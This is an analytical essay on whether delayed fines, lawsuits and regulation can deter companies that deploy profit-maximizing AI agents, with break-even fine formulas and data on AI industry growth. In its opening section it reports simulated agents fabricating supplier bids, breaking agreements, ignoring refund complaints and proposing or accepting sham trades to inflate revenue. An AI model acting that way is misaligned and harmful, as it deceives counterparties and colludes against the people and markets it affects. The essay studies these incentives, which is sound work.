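# Early Gains and Late Penalties in Aggressive AI Agent Deployment

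## The argument about early gains and late penalties

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can compare suppliers, write emails, place orders and change prices. A company that gives an agent a commercial job must decide how much to ask of it and how closely to control it. Aggressive deployment means using agents with open-ended goals, broad powers or weak safeguards in order to make larger gains sooner.

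The argument is that a company that deploys AI agents aggressively may collect its gains long before anything goes wrong, a court rules against it or a law forbids what it did. The company may eventually be penalized, but a penalty ten years away may do little to change what it does this year. Regulators, insurers, boards and the people who write industry norms therefore have to judge whether penalties will come in time to deter the company, or to stop or undo the damage.

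### Maximizers, limited-ambition agents and defectors

Vending-Bench, a test from the firm Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the models were told only to end a simulated year with the largest bank balance they could. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. An agent with that kind of instruction is a maximizer, because the instruction sets no balance at which it should stop. Later runs with Claude Opus 5 raised the record mean balance to $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, that model also fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A simulation in which no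 overseer steps in is weak evidence about live businesses, but it illustrates the behavior the instruction rewards.

The owner of the same machine could instead tell the agent to keep it stocked, cover its costs, make a $300 profit each month, and then leave prices and suppliers alone until the next month. This limited-ambition agent works toward a bounded target and stops, so once it has made the $300, it gains nothing by lying to a supplier.

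A target gives an agent no reason to go beyond it, but it can still create pressure to reach it, and it doesn't limit how the agent does so. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the two competing roasters had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Some of the models running the rival roaster accepted, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

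If most companies in a trade keep their agents bounded, by written code or by habit, a company that breaks this norm is a defector. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the term to AI developers. A developer cooperates while it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects when it lets its investment fall below that level. The paper also explains why one defection tends to lead to others. A company that cuts its spending on safety moves up in the race and pushes its rivals down, which gives them a reason to cut too. Companies that only deploy agents face the same pressure if those with unbounded agents earn more.

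### Why defection might limit itself

On the hopeful view, nobody needs to worry much about defectors, because the failures and penalties that follow defection make it unprofitable without special enforcement. The unbounded agent malfunctions and loses money or customers, the people it has harmed sue, and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues credit market forces, liability law and regulation with keeping safety standards tolerable in older industries. They think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain from reaching the market early.

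Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once, long before anyone trusted such a system with consequential decisions. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field in safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its license and was on its way to closing in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

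Four companies make a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave the verdict open on one of them, Tesla. Self-driving cars are also a favorable case, because when a car hits someone, everyone can see which company's car it was, and a regulator can already revoke the company's license. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they discuss social media, where harm is very hard to trace to a product, TikTok pushed its competitors toward feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. A pricing agent that invents a rival bid looks more like the social media case. The supplier who gives way does not know that the bid was false, so the agent is not caught, unlike the robot that stole paperclips.

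The Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows two further exceptions. A deployer might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, given the wider damage it could cause. Companies might also adopt AI so fast that regulators could not intervene until too late, though the essay knew of no example in consequential tasks as of 2025. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two writers for the Institute, keeps their general view but concedes that the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking. It notes that concrete federal action had yet to come even on transparency and auditing, where the writers and their opponents agree.

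### The objection in premises

The objection to the hopeful view grants that penalties exist. It concerns their timing, and it runs as follows.

1. Gains come first. Extra profit, customers and data begin to flow when the agent starts work.
2. Outside penalties pass through slow channels. Somebody has to discover the harm, and then a court has to rule or a legislature has to make a rule that binds.
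3. Gains can compound in the meantime, because the deployer can spend them on further growth or on weakening the penalties to come.
4. So a penalty may come too late to deter the conduct or to undo it.

Premise 1 is persuasive because of banked gains (cash, customers, data, a research lead), which a deployer keeps even if the conduct stops. Askell and colleagues describe how a first mover can secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals and make it costly for users to switch. They also admit that first-mover advantages do not always exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer, and some economists think the advantages of moving later are often greater. For that reason, Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

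Ruthlessness also does not always pay, even early on. In the main test by Sugiura and colleagues, each firm tried to maximize its net income over 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused every sham trade in the other experiment, earned the most, averaging $15,925 to GPT-6 Astra's $14,369. With three runs each and a standard deviation of about $3,500 for Sonnet, that is close to a tie, but even a tie is a reason not to take it for granted that scruples cost money.

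Premise 2 involves three delays. The detection lag runs from the harmful act or failure until someone able to respond learns of it. The litigation lag runs from detection to a binding court order or payment. The lawmaking lag runs from recognition of a problem to a new binding rule that someone enforces. A case need not involve both litigation and lawmaking, but it nearly always requires detection.

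The word "outside" is there because an agent can also hurt its deployer directly, with no judge involved, for example by driving away the deployer's best customers. This can happen through over-optimization, which means pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal so hard that the real goal suffers. The objection therefore must also assume that self-inflicted losses arrive late or stay small. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* is a well-known account of how the losses could arrive late, in which people really do get richer for a while before the stand-ins stop matching the goals.

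If premise 3 holds, defection is self-reinforcing. Whether it holds depends on excess growth, the amount by which the defector outgrows its restrained rivals. A company that grows by 30 percent in an industry that grows by 30 percent gains no market share. However, Askell and colleagues point out that the further a leader gets ahead of the second-place company, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A defector that comes to dominate the market might then become more cautious, though by that time the restrained companies will have lost.

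The conclusion is only that a penalty *may* come too late. A defender of the hopeful view can accept premises 1 to 3 and reply that companies look ahead, so a firm that expects a ruinous judgment in year six has a reason to behave in year one. This is a good reply, because a delayed penalty can still deter. But delay lowers the penalty's present value and usually makes it less certain, and the premises do not include the amounts and dates needed to tell whether enough deterrence remains.

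### Three meanings of "too late"

People who argue about late penalties often mean different things by "late", and at least three need to be kept apart.

A penalty can come too late to change the managers' decision, but its date matters only through what they expect when they decide. A fine that comes after eight years can still affect the decision if everyone expected it and it was large enough, while a fine that nobody expected can be too late even if it comes after eight months.

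A penalty can also come too late to reverse the harm. A deployer can repay an overcharged customer with interest after ten years, but no payment can reopen a supplier that went out of business in the second year or recall private data that has spread. Even disgorgement, a court order to give up profits made by unlawful conduct, can leave the supplier closed. Askell and colleagues worry about this with AI in particular, because irreversible or catastrophic failures become more likely as people rely on more general systems in more domains, which makes waiting to see what goes wrong a poor way to learn.

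Finally, the penalty can come too late to bind the deployer at all. In ordinary cases, the company has gone bankrupt or moved to another country, which Askell and colleagues think AI companies can generally do easily. They add that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. In the most extreme case, the deployer has gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition, including courts and governments.

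The law can penalize a company, deter it, or make its victims whole, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A large fine paid six years after the fact shows that the law could still reach the company. It does not show that the prospect of the fine restrained anyone, and it certainly does not show that the victims are whole again.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a more general form of this worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a society can steer a technology easily only while it is young, when nobody can know enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, it would have been simple in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with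 lead in gasoline. By the time these problems were well known, decades later, change had become very hard.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, turns this into a formal argument. Trying to control a technology by predicting its effects early fails because the predictions are unreliable, while reacting to the effects as they unfold fails because the technology has become hard to change. Changing an established technology means changing many others that depend on it. According to the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early predictions are unreliable because effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which are the same steps that make it hard to change. Adam Thierer, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological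 Determinism* (2018), adds that citizens quickly get used to new tools and expect more of them, while governments have become less able to adapt.

The Collingridge dilemma is usually described as one society facing one technology, with nobody profiting from the delay. The argument about aggressive deployment adds a competitor who does. The defector makes money each month until discovery or judgment and can spend some of it on prolonging the delay, while rivals who keep the norm lose business. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), recall that Collingridge listed competition between firms, states or regional blocs among the obstacles to control. His concern, though, was that competitors all end up perfecting the same technology and stop looking for alternatives, not that one of them gains from the delay.

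Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can say early in a technology's life how much of it is worth paying for. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge thought, this remedy fails along with every other. Croy replies that prediction is not so hopeless, because most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and hindsight, and people can predict their effects with varying degrees of reliability. AI agents that set prices and negotiate contracts surely belong in that middle range. Although the agents are new, courts and regulators have long records of how they deal with overcharging, false statements in negotiation and price-fixing.

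### What a judge of the matter has to estimate

Anyone who wants to get from "may come too late" to a verdict on a particular deployer needs the following, in this order:

1. the break-even point, meaning how large and how likely a penalty must be, at a given delay, to cancel the gain;
2. how fast the gains grow compared with those of restrained rivals, how long they last and how much of them the deployer has banked;
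3. when over-optimization begins to cost the deployer its own money;
4. the detection lag;
5. the litigation lag, and how much of the gain or the loss a court recovers at the end of it;
6. the lawmaking lag;
7. in which of the three senses, if any, the resulting penalty comes too late;
8. how far insurers, regulators or contract terms could bring it forward, and at what cost.

To illustrate these estimates, suppose a wholesaler called Ostrand buys from the same manufacturers and sells to the same shops as its rivals, and they all use AI agents for pricing and contracts. The rivals use bounded agents, which work toward a fixed margin, stay within price limits and pass unusual terms to a person. Ostrand removes these bounds and lets its agent set prices and negotiate contracts for maximum profit. In the first year, Ostrand earns $1 billion more than it would have with a bounded agent.

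Nobody outside the company has complained yet. Ostrand's managers do not know exactly how the agent got its terms. Some of the money may come from better forecasts of demand, and some from citing rival bids that never existed. The $1 billion is the only figure so far, and nobody can tell from it how much Ostrand would keep if it had to stop tomorrow.

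## Calculating whether a late penalty still deters

Ostrand's managers have $1 billion more than a bounded agent would have earned them, and they know a court may one day fine the company for how it got the money. Economists usually model the choice to risk such a fine as a bet. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. If the gain is G, the fine is F and the probability of paying it is p, the fine deters an offender who cares only about the average outcome if pF is greater than G, or equivalently if F is greater than G/p.

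If Ostrand has a 30 percent chance of paying, the fine must exceed $3.3 billion to deter it. A fine equal to the gain is far too small, because Ostrand would pay nothing seven times out of ten.

The 30 percent is a reasonable assumption. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large public companies come to light. After detection, the company still has to lose the case or settle, and then pay. If half of the detected frauds ended in payment, p would be about 17 percent.

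### Adding time

Becker's condition has no dates in it. To add them, suppose that Ostrand pays after T years and that the money it keeps in the meantime earns a yearly return r. By the time the fine falls due, the gain has grown to G(1 + r)^T, and the expected fine has to exceed that larger sum:

F > G(1 + r)^T / p

If the $1 billion earns 15 percent a year for four years, it grows to $1.75 billion, and the fine must exceed $5.8 billion. If it doubles every year, it grows to $16 billion, and the fine must exceed $53 billion. The table gives the break-even fine for other delays, with p still at 30 percent.

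| Delay before payment | Money earns 15% a year | Money earns 50% a year | Money doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 2 years | $4.4 billion | $7.5 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 4 years | $5.8 billion | $16.9 billion | $53.3 billion |
| 8 years | $10.2 billion | $85.4 billion | $853 billion |

A delay weakens a fine modestly at ordinary rates of return and severely at very high ones. At 15 percent a year, five years of delay weaken a fine about as much as halving the chance of paying it. If the early gains double every year, one year of delay has the same effect. Most of the disagreement about whether late penalties deter is therefore about r, the rate of return.

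Here r is the total return on the retained money, not the company's growth relative to its rivals. Even a company that grows no faster than its rivals finds a fixed fine easier to pay in year four than in year one.

A regulator who already knows the largest fine available can turn the formula around and ask how long a delay that fine can stand:

T = ln(pF/G) / ln(1 + r)

A $10 billion fine would still deter Ostrand after almost eight years if the money earns 15 percent a year. If the money doubles every year, the fine stops deterring Ostrand after about 19 months.

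These figures cover only the first year's gain. If Ostrand makes another $1 billion in each of the next three years and invests it at 15 percent, it will have $5.7 billion by the end of year four, and the break-even fine rises to $19 billion. The formula also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk. The fine needed to deter it will be lower if its board fears a ruinous judgment and higher if its founder likes taking risks.

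### Tying the fine to the grown gain

There is a neat way around the delay. Instead of naming a sum in advance, the law can set the fine at a multiple k of whatever the gain has grown into by the day of judgment. The fine is then kG(1 + r)^T, and it deters if

pkG(1 + r)^T > G(1 + r)^T

The growth term cancels from both sides, which leaves pk > 1. With p at 30 percent, any multiple k above about 3.3 deters Ostrand, whether the judgment comes after two years or twenty. Lawmakers therefore don't have to forecast how long cases will take or how fast the company will grow. Disgorgement of the grown gain sets k at 1, so it can't satisfy the condition even when payment is certain.

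The multiple has to apply to what the money actually grew to. Suppose a court instead multiplies the original $1 billion plus four years of interest at 5 percent a year. If Ostrand earned 15 percent a year, the multiple has to be 4.8 instead of 3.3. If its money doubled every year, the multiple has to be about 44.

Motchenkova and Kort (2006), in *Analysis of Current Penalty Schemes for Violations of Antitrust Laws*, compared fixed and proportional fines in a mathematical model of a price-fixing firm. The firm decides at each moment how far to raise its price above the competitive level, and the antitrust authority may catch it while it overcharges. A fixed fine large enough to stop the price-fixing completely also bankrupted the firm. Even moderate fines stopped the price-fixing in the long run if they were proportional to the firm's gains so far.

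This supports the proportional fine less than it seems to. In the model, the firm starts with no illegal gains, so it faces no fine. It fixes prices until the potential fine grows too large, then stops. The authority cannot punish a firm that has already stopped, so the firm keeps what it made. Under the same rule, Ostrand could run the unbounded agent for a few years, put the bounds back and keep the money. The condition pk > 1 deters from the start only if courts can punish conduct that has ended. Motchenkova and Kort also add up past gains without interest, so their model doesn't test whether a proportional fine grows as fast as reinvested money.

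A low p also remains a problem. If Ostrand has only a 5 percent chance of paying, the multiple must exceed 20, and few legislatures would enact such a penalty and few judges would impose it. p may also fall as T grows, because witnesses forget, companies delete records, and prosecutors move on to other cases. If a tenth of the surviving cases collapse each year after year four, Ostrand's chance of paying falls from 30 percent to about 20 percent by year eight, and the multiple must rise from 3.3 to 5.1. So although the delay cancels out of the growth term, it can still raise the required multiple by lowering p.

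Courts also cannot value some gains. Motchenkova and Kort note that illegal gains are hard to estimate even in ordinary price-fixing cases, and that authorities commonly use a percentage of turnover instead. For Ostrand, a court would have to estimate what a bounded agent would have earned, then separate the money that came from false rival bids from the money that came from better forecasts. That is difficult, but experts could at least use invoices to support their estimates. If the gain is a research lead or a store of customer data, the court has to guess what the company would have become without it. If the court underestimates the gain, a penalty set as a multiple of it will be too small.

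### Why the fine may not be able to rise

Becker famously concluded from his model that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because police and courts cost money while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If that worked for companies, lawmakers could make up for any delay by raising the fine, but there are several obstacles.

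The first obstacle is that the law may limit the fine or bar it altogether. Drawing on a 2002 survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, Motchenkova and Kort found that most of those countries capped cartel fines at a fixed sum or at 10 percent of the firm's yearly turnover. With a 10 percent cap, Ostrand would need sales of more than $58 billion a year before a court could impose the $5.8 billion fine. If the limitation period, the legal deadline for bringing a case, ends before anyone discovers the false bids, p drops to zero and no fine is large enough to deter, unless the law starts the period at discovery.

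Authorities also hold back from penalties the law would allow. Admati and colleagues say that authorities may worry that a very large fine would harm innocent employees and customers, and that political forces may protect companies that seem important. Both tendencies favor the defector that has grown the most.

Even when damages are uncapped, a court cannot take more than the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because it would never have to pay most of them.

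For Ostrand, this gives a second break-even point. Let W be the grown gain and A everything else the company owns at the time of judgment. The worst a court can do is take both, so deterrence requires p(A + W) to exceed W, or

A > W(1 − p) / p

For a penalty to deter Ostrand when p is 30 percent, Ostrand must own other assets worth at least 2.3 times what it has made from the conduct. If the $1 billion has grown to $1.75 billion, it needs about $4.1 billion in other assets, which a large wholesaler might well have. If the $1 billion has grown to $16 billion, it needs more than $37 billion. The proportional fine has the same limit, because a fine of 3.3 times the retained money always exceeds that money, and Ostrand must pay the rest from other assets. A start-up that owns only what its agent has made can lose only that, and has a 70 percent chance of keeping it.

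Shavell finds that the problem is smaller when the law punishes only carelessness, because a company that takes proper care is then not liable at all. If courts treated removing an agent's bounds as careless, Ostrand would eliminate its risk of liability by keeping them. Under a rule that made it pay for any harm, keeping the bounds would only make payment less likely.

Liability insurance could increase the money available to pay damages, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. Shavell points out that if a person with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers requiring a minimum level of assets or coverage, but warns that this could exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate despite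 having few assets.

### Managers who will be gone

The calculation so far treats the company as the decision-maker, but managers make its decisions and have their own time horizons. Suppose the manager who removed the agent's bounds receives a $10 million bonus in the first year, and there is a 50 percent chance that by year four she will have left and nobody will pursue her. If she invests the bonus at 15 percent, she will have about $17.5 million by then. Her chance of paying is half the company's, or 15 percent, so the personal penalty would have to exceed $117 million to deter her. Very few managers own that much, so she is judgment-proof as well.

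Her employer may shield her further. In a model by Admati and colleagues, a company sets its manager's stock-based pay to maximize profit after fines, and the manager then chooses how much harmful activity to engage in. When the government raises the fines, the company can rewrite her contract to undo much or all of the effect. If the government fines the manager personally, the company can give her a larger equity stake, promise to cover her losses or buy her insurance. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies are in that position. But it shows why a penalty that looks heavy enough to deter may never reach the person who makes the decision.

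Thanassoulis (2025), in *The Problem of Business Evil*, reaches a bleaker result, also in theory. A decision maker privately discovers that something he thought was harmless is doing harm. He can stop and pay a fine now, or carry on and pay a larger one when the facts come out, unless a merger or his own death comes first. Thanassoulis shows that every such person, however ethical, will carry on if he learns of the harm late enough. This fits Ostrand well, since its managers don't yet know how the agent got its terms and may find out only when they are close to leaving.

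The evidence on real managers is thinner and mostly indirect. Admati and colleagues cite one study that found chief executives who could already cash in stock options at a profit were more likely to misreport earnings, and another that found financial advisers with proven misconduct got new jobs fairly easily. Both findings fit the idea that personal gains come early and personal penalties are light, but neither study measured how many managers had left or collected their bonuses before any penalty was imposed. A board can check its own contracts to see when bonuses vest and whether the company can take them back.

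### Experiments on delay

The formulas assume that people treat a delayed penalty as a smaller one. Researchers have tested this directly, though not on companies.

Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, had 296 people, students and non-students, play a card-guessing game in a laboratory at Harvard. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one 40 cents. In four of the 28 rounds, players could cheat to guarantee themselves the dollar, possibly at the expense of a donation to charity. The experimenters caught a quarter of the cheating, and each time fined the player a dollar and suspended them for a round. Some players learned immediately whether they had been caught, and others learned two rounds later. In each group, some players were punished as soon as they found out and others two rounds after that.

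Players who got both the news and the punishment quickly cheated 38.2 percent of the time. The rate rose to 53.2 percent when the news was quick and the punishment late, as discounting predicts. It was 50.4 percent when the news was late and the punishment followed promptly. When both came late, the rate was 37.5 percent, so this deterred cheating about as well as when both came quickly. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that a long wait in uncertainty may produce dread that makes up for the delay, although they admit that neither the standard theory of discounting nor the theory of dread predicts the whole pattern.

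The second test, *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), used real speeding tickets from automatic cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. When the cameras started up, missing approvals and then a staff shortage delayed many tickets by up to three months. Among 14,250 tickets from this period, those sent four or more weeks after the offense were 7 to 9 percent less likely to be paid on time. Dušek and Traxler later randomized the order in which officials processed another 11,250 tickets. These showed no such drop, but fewer than 3 percent were sent more than four weeks after the offense, so they were a poor test of long delays. The 7 to 9 percent estimate therefore comes from accidental rather than randomized delays, though Dušek and Traxler control for the camera, the month and many other factors.

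How late a ticket was did not reliably change its effect on speeding, however. After receiving one, drivers cut the share of their trips above the speed limit by 34 to 44 percent. Dušek and Traxler had surveyed economists and criminologists, who expected quick tickets to work considerably better than late ones. The researchers' explanation is that drivers learn from any ticket that the cameras work, but also infer from a late one that the office issuing it is badly organized and may not chase unpaid fines.

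Neither study offers much reassurance about Ostrand, because the growth of retained money, the most important quantity in the break-even formula, was practically absent from both experiments. In the laboratory, the longest delay lasted a few rounds of a 45-minute session, and everyone received their earnings at the end, so nobody could invest the proceeds of cheating before the fine came. The drivers waited about 100 days at most for tickets of around $40, and even a driver who could earn 15 percent a year would gain only about $1.50 from that delay. Both studies also concern the feelings of individuals, and a finance department that plans to pay a fine out of four years of reinvested profit may feel no dread.

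The ticket study also differs from Ostrand's case in that it measured what drivers did after receiving a penalty, whereas the formula is about what a company does because it expects one. The finding about payment is the most likely to carry over to companies. If managers take a slow regulator for a weak one, a delay lowers their estimate of p as well as giving them time to reinvest.

### Common errors

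The most common error is to treat the size of a fine as its deterrent value. A $5 billion fine on Ostrand would be five times the first year's gain. But if the managers face a 30 percent chance of paying it after four years, and their money earns 15 percent a year, its expected cost when they decide is only about $860 million. If their money doubles every year, that falls to $94 million. Investors seem to understand this. According to Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, corporate fines seldom move the company's share price, even when they set records. A flat share price doesn't prove that a fine was too small, since investors may have expected it, but a fine with no noticeable cost to shareholders is unlikely to have worried the board.

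People also confuse the fine an authority announces with the money it collects. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* puts collection rates well below 50 percent at several enforcement agencies and at 4 percent for the US Department of Justice. The value of p should account for unpaid fines, and a regulator who assumes every announced fine is paid will overestimate deterrence, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

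A faster penalty can still deter less if the authority reduces the fine to get it sooner. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a fine paid after one year instead of four has a present value about 50 percent higher. Cutting the fine by more than about a third outweighs that benefit, unless the company also becomes more likely to pay. Admati and colleagues report that in May 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan began offering companies that report their own fraud a way to avoid prosecution and fines entirely, provided they make reasonable efforts to compensate the victims. In their model, such deep reductions can increase misconduct even when they end it sooner.

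A penalty can deter even when it comes late. If Ostrand earns 15 percent a year on its money, an eight-year delay only triples the fine needed, from $3.3 billion to $10.2 billion. A court could still impose that fine on a company with enough assets, in a country without a low cap on fines.

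## Estimating how fast the gains grow and how long they last

Ostrand made $1 billion from its unbounded agent in one year. The fine needed to deter it depends on how much more it makes in later years, and the danger to its rivals depends on whether its lead keeps growing. Future gains and a growing lead are both easy to overestimate, because AI is growing so fast that almost every company that sells or uses it can look as if it is far outpacing its rivals.

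### Growth relative to rivals

The most common mistake is to treat the industry's growth rate as the gain from aggressive deployment. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. But demand was rising for all AI companies, and a more cautious company would have got much of that growth too. Crediting the whole twelvefold increase to aggressive deployment would therefore overstate its effect.

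Only the defector's excess growth over its restrained rivals can count as the result of aggression. Suppose the rivals' revenue is multiplied by R each year and the defector's by D. If they start out the same size, then after t years the defector is (D/R)^t times as large as a rival, and its relative lead doubles every

ln 2 / ln(D/R) years.

If rivals' revenue grows tenfold a year and the defector's grows twelvefold, D/R is 1.2. The defector's revenue then doubles about every 3.3 months, but the ratio of its revenue to its rivals' takes 3.8 years to double. If it starts with a tenth of the market, it needs about 12 years to reach half.

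The growth of the defector's lead depends on the ratio of the two growth rates, not the difference between them. If the defector grows twelvefold a year and its rivals grow tenfold, the defector pulls ahead by 20 percent a year. Subtracting the percentage increases (1,100 minus 900) gives 200 percentage points, which greatly overstates how fast the lead grows. The result is also very sensitive to errors in either rate. If the rivals grow elevenfold instead of tenfold, the lead takes eight years to double instead of just under four.

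The industry's growth still belongs in the break-even fine, which depends on total returns, but not in a judgment of whether defection is self-reinforcing.

### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious pair for trying the arithmetic, though neither is a clean example of a defector or a restrained rival. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic reported a rise of about 47 percent, to roughly $17 billion. Either rate, if it continued for a year, would multiply revenue about fivefold. But OpenAI's revenue rose by at most 2 percent relative to Anthropic's over the quarter, a difference small enough to be due to rounding.

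One quarter earlier, Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 140 percent, so a projection of its lead from that quarter would have been badly wrong by the next. OpenAI's recovery may not have lasted either. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That was no higher than two months before, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections.

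The data are also poor. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That month, the company told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The two measures may not cover the same sales, but they differ by 40 percent, which is twice the yearly excess growth in the example above. The article also notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. This accounting difference affects growth rates less than revenue levels, as long as neither company changes its method or mix of sales.

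Anthropic's run rate has the same weakness. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* gives about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May 2026 and more than $65 billion by the end of July, all from press reports. Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The quarterly revenue in the prospectus is a better starting point for estimating excess growth.

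### Capability and research speed

A defector might also gain a technical lead. The best-known measure of technical progress is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold a year. Both are industry rates, based on the best models from all companies, so neither should go into D without also going into R.

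By May, the best models had also become too capable for the test to measure reliably, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. The models did worse on judgment than on coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

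Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such charts mislead people about real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, offers some support. None of the six models she tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

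That index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing a lead in points by that rate gives the lead in time. In Epoch AI's data to June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0. That 0.3-point lead equals about eight days of progress, but the uncertainty in each score is many times larger than the lead.

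A company could do better than this if it used AI to speed up its own research. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models for the ratings, so the figure is weak evidence without an outside check.

METR provided an estimate in November, after 11 weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in computing power. Readers cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most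 of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 1.9 compares Anthropic only with its own past. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't measure excess growth, because Anthropic's rivals may have sped up as well. If all the companies doubled their pace together, none would gain a lead, but everyone would face the risks of better models sooner.

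### How long leads last

Leads in AI capability have usually been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small, so some of these changes could be noise.

Seven weeks is too short an estimate of how long a company stays ahead, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o3 took first place in April 2025, and three more OpenAI models held it in turn before Google's Gemini 3 Pro took over in November. OpenAI therefore led for seven months, although none of its models led for much longer than two. For an AI developer, how long the company leads is a better guide to how long it can profit from being ahead.

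Cheaper imitators take a similar time to catch up. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show how far these models lag behind the leaders. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 152.7, a level closed models had first passed seven months earlier. Kimi K2.6, released in April, was five months behind. Because the scores have such wide margins of error, the true lags could easily be a few months shorter or longer.

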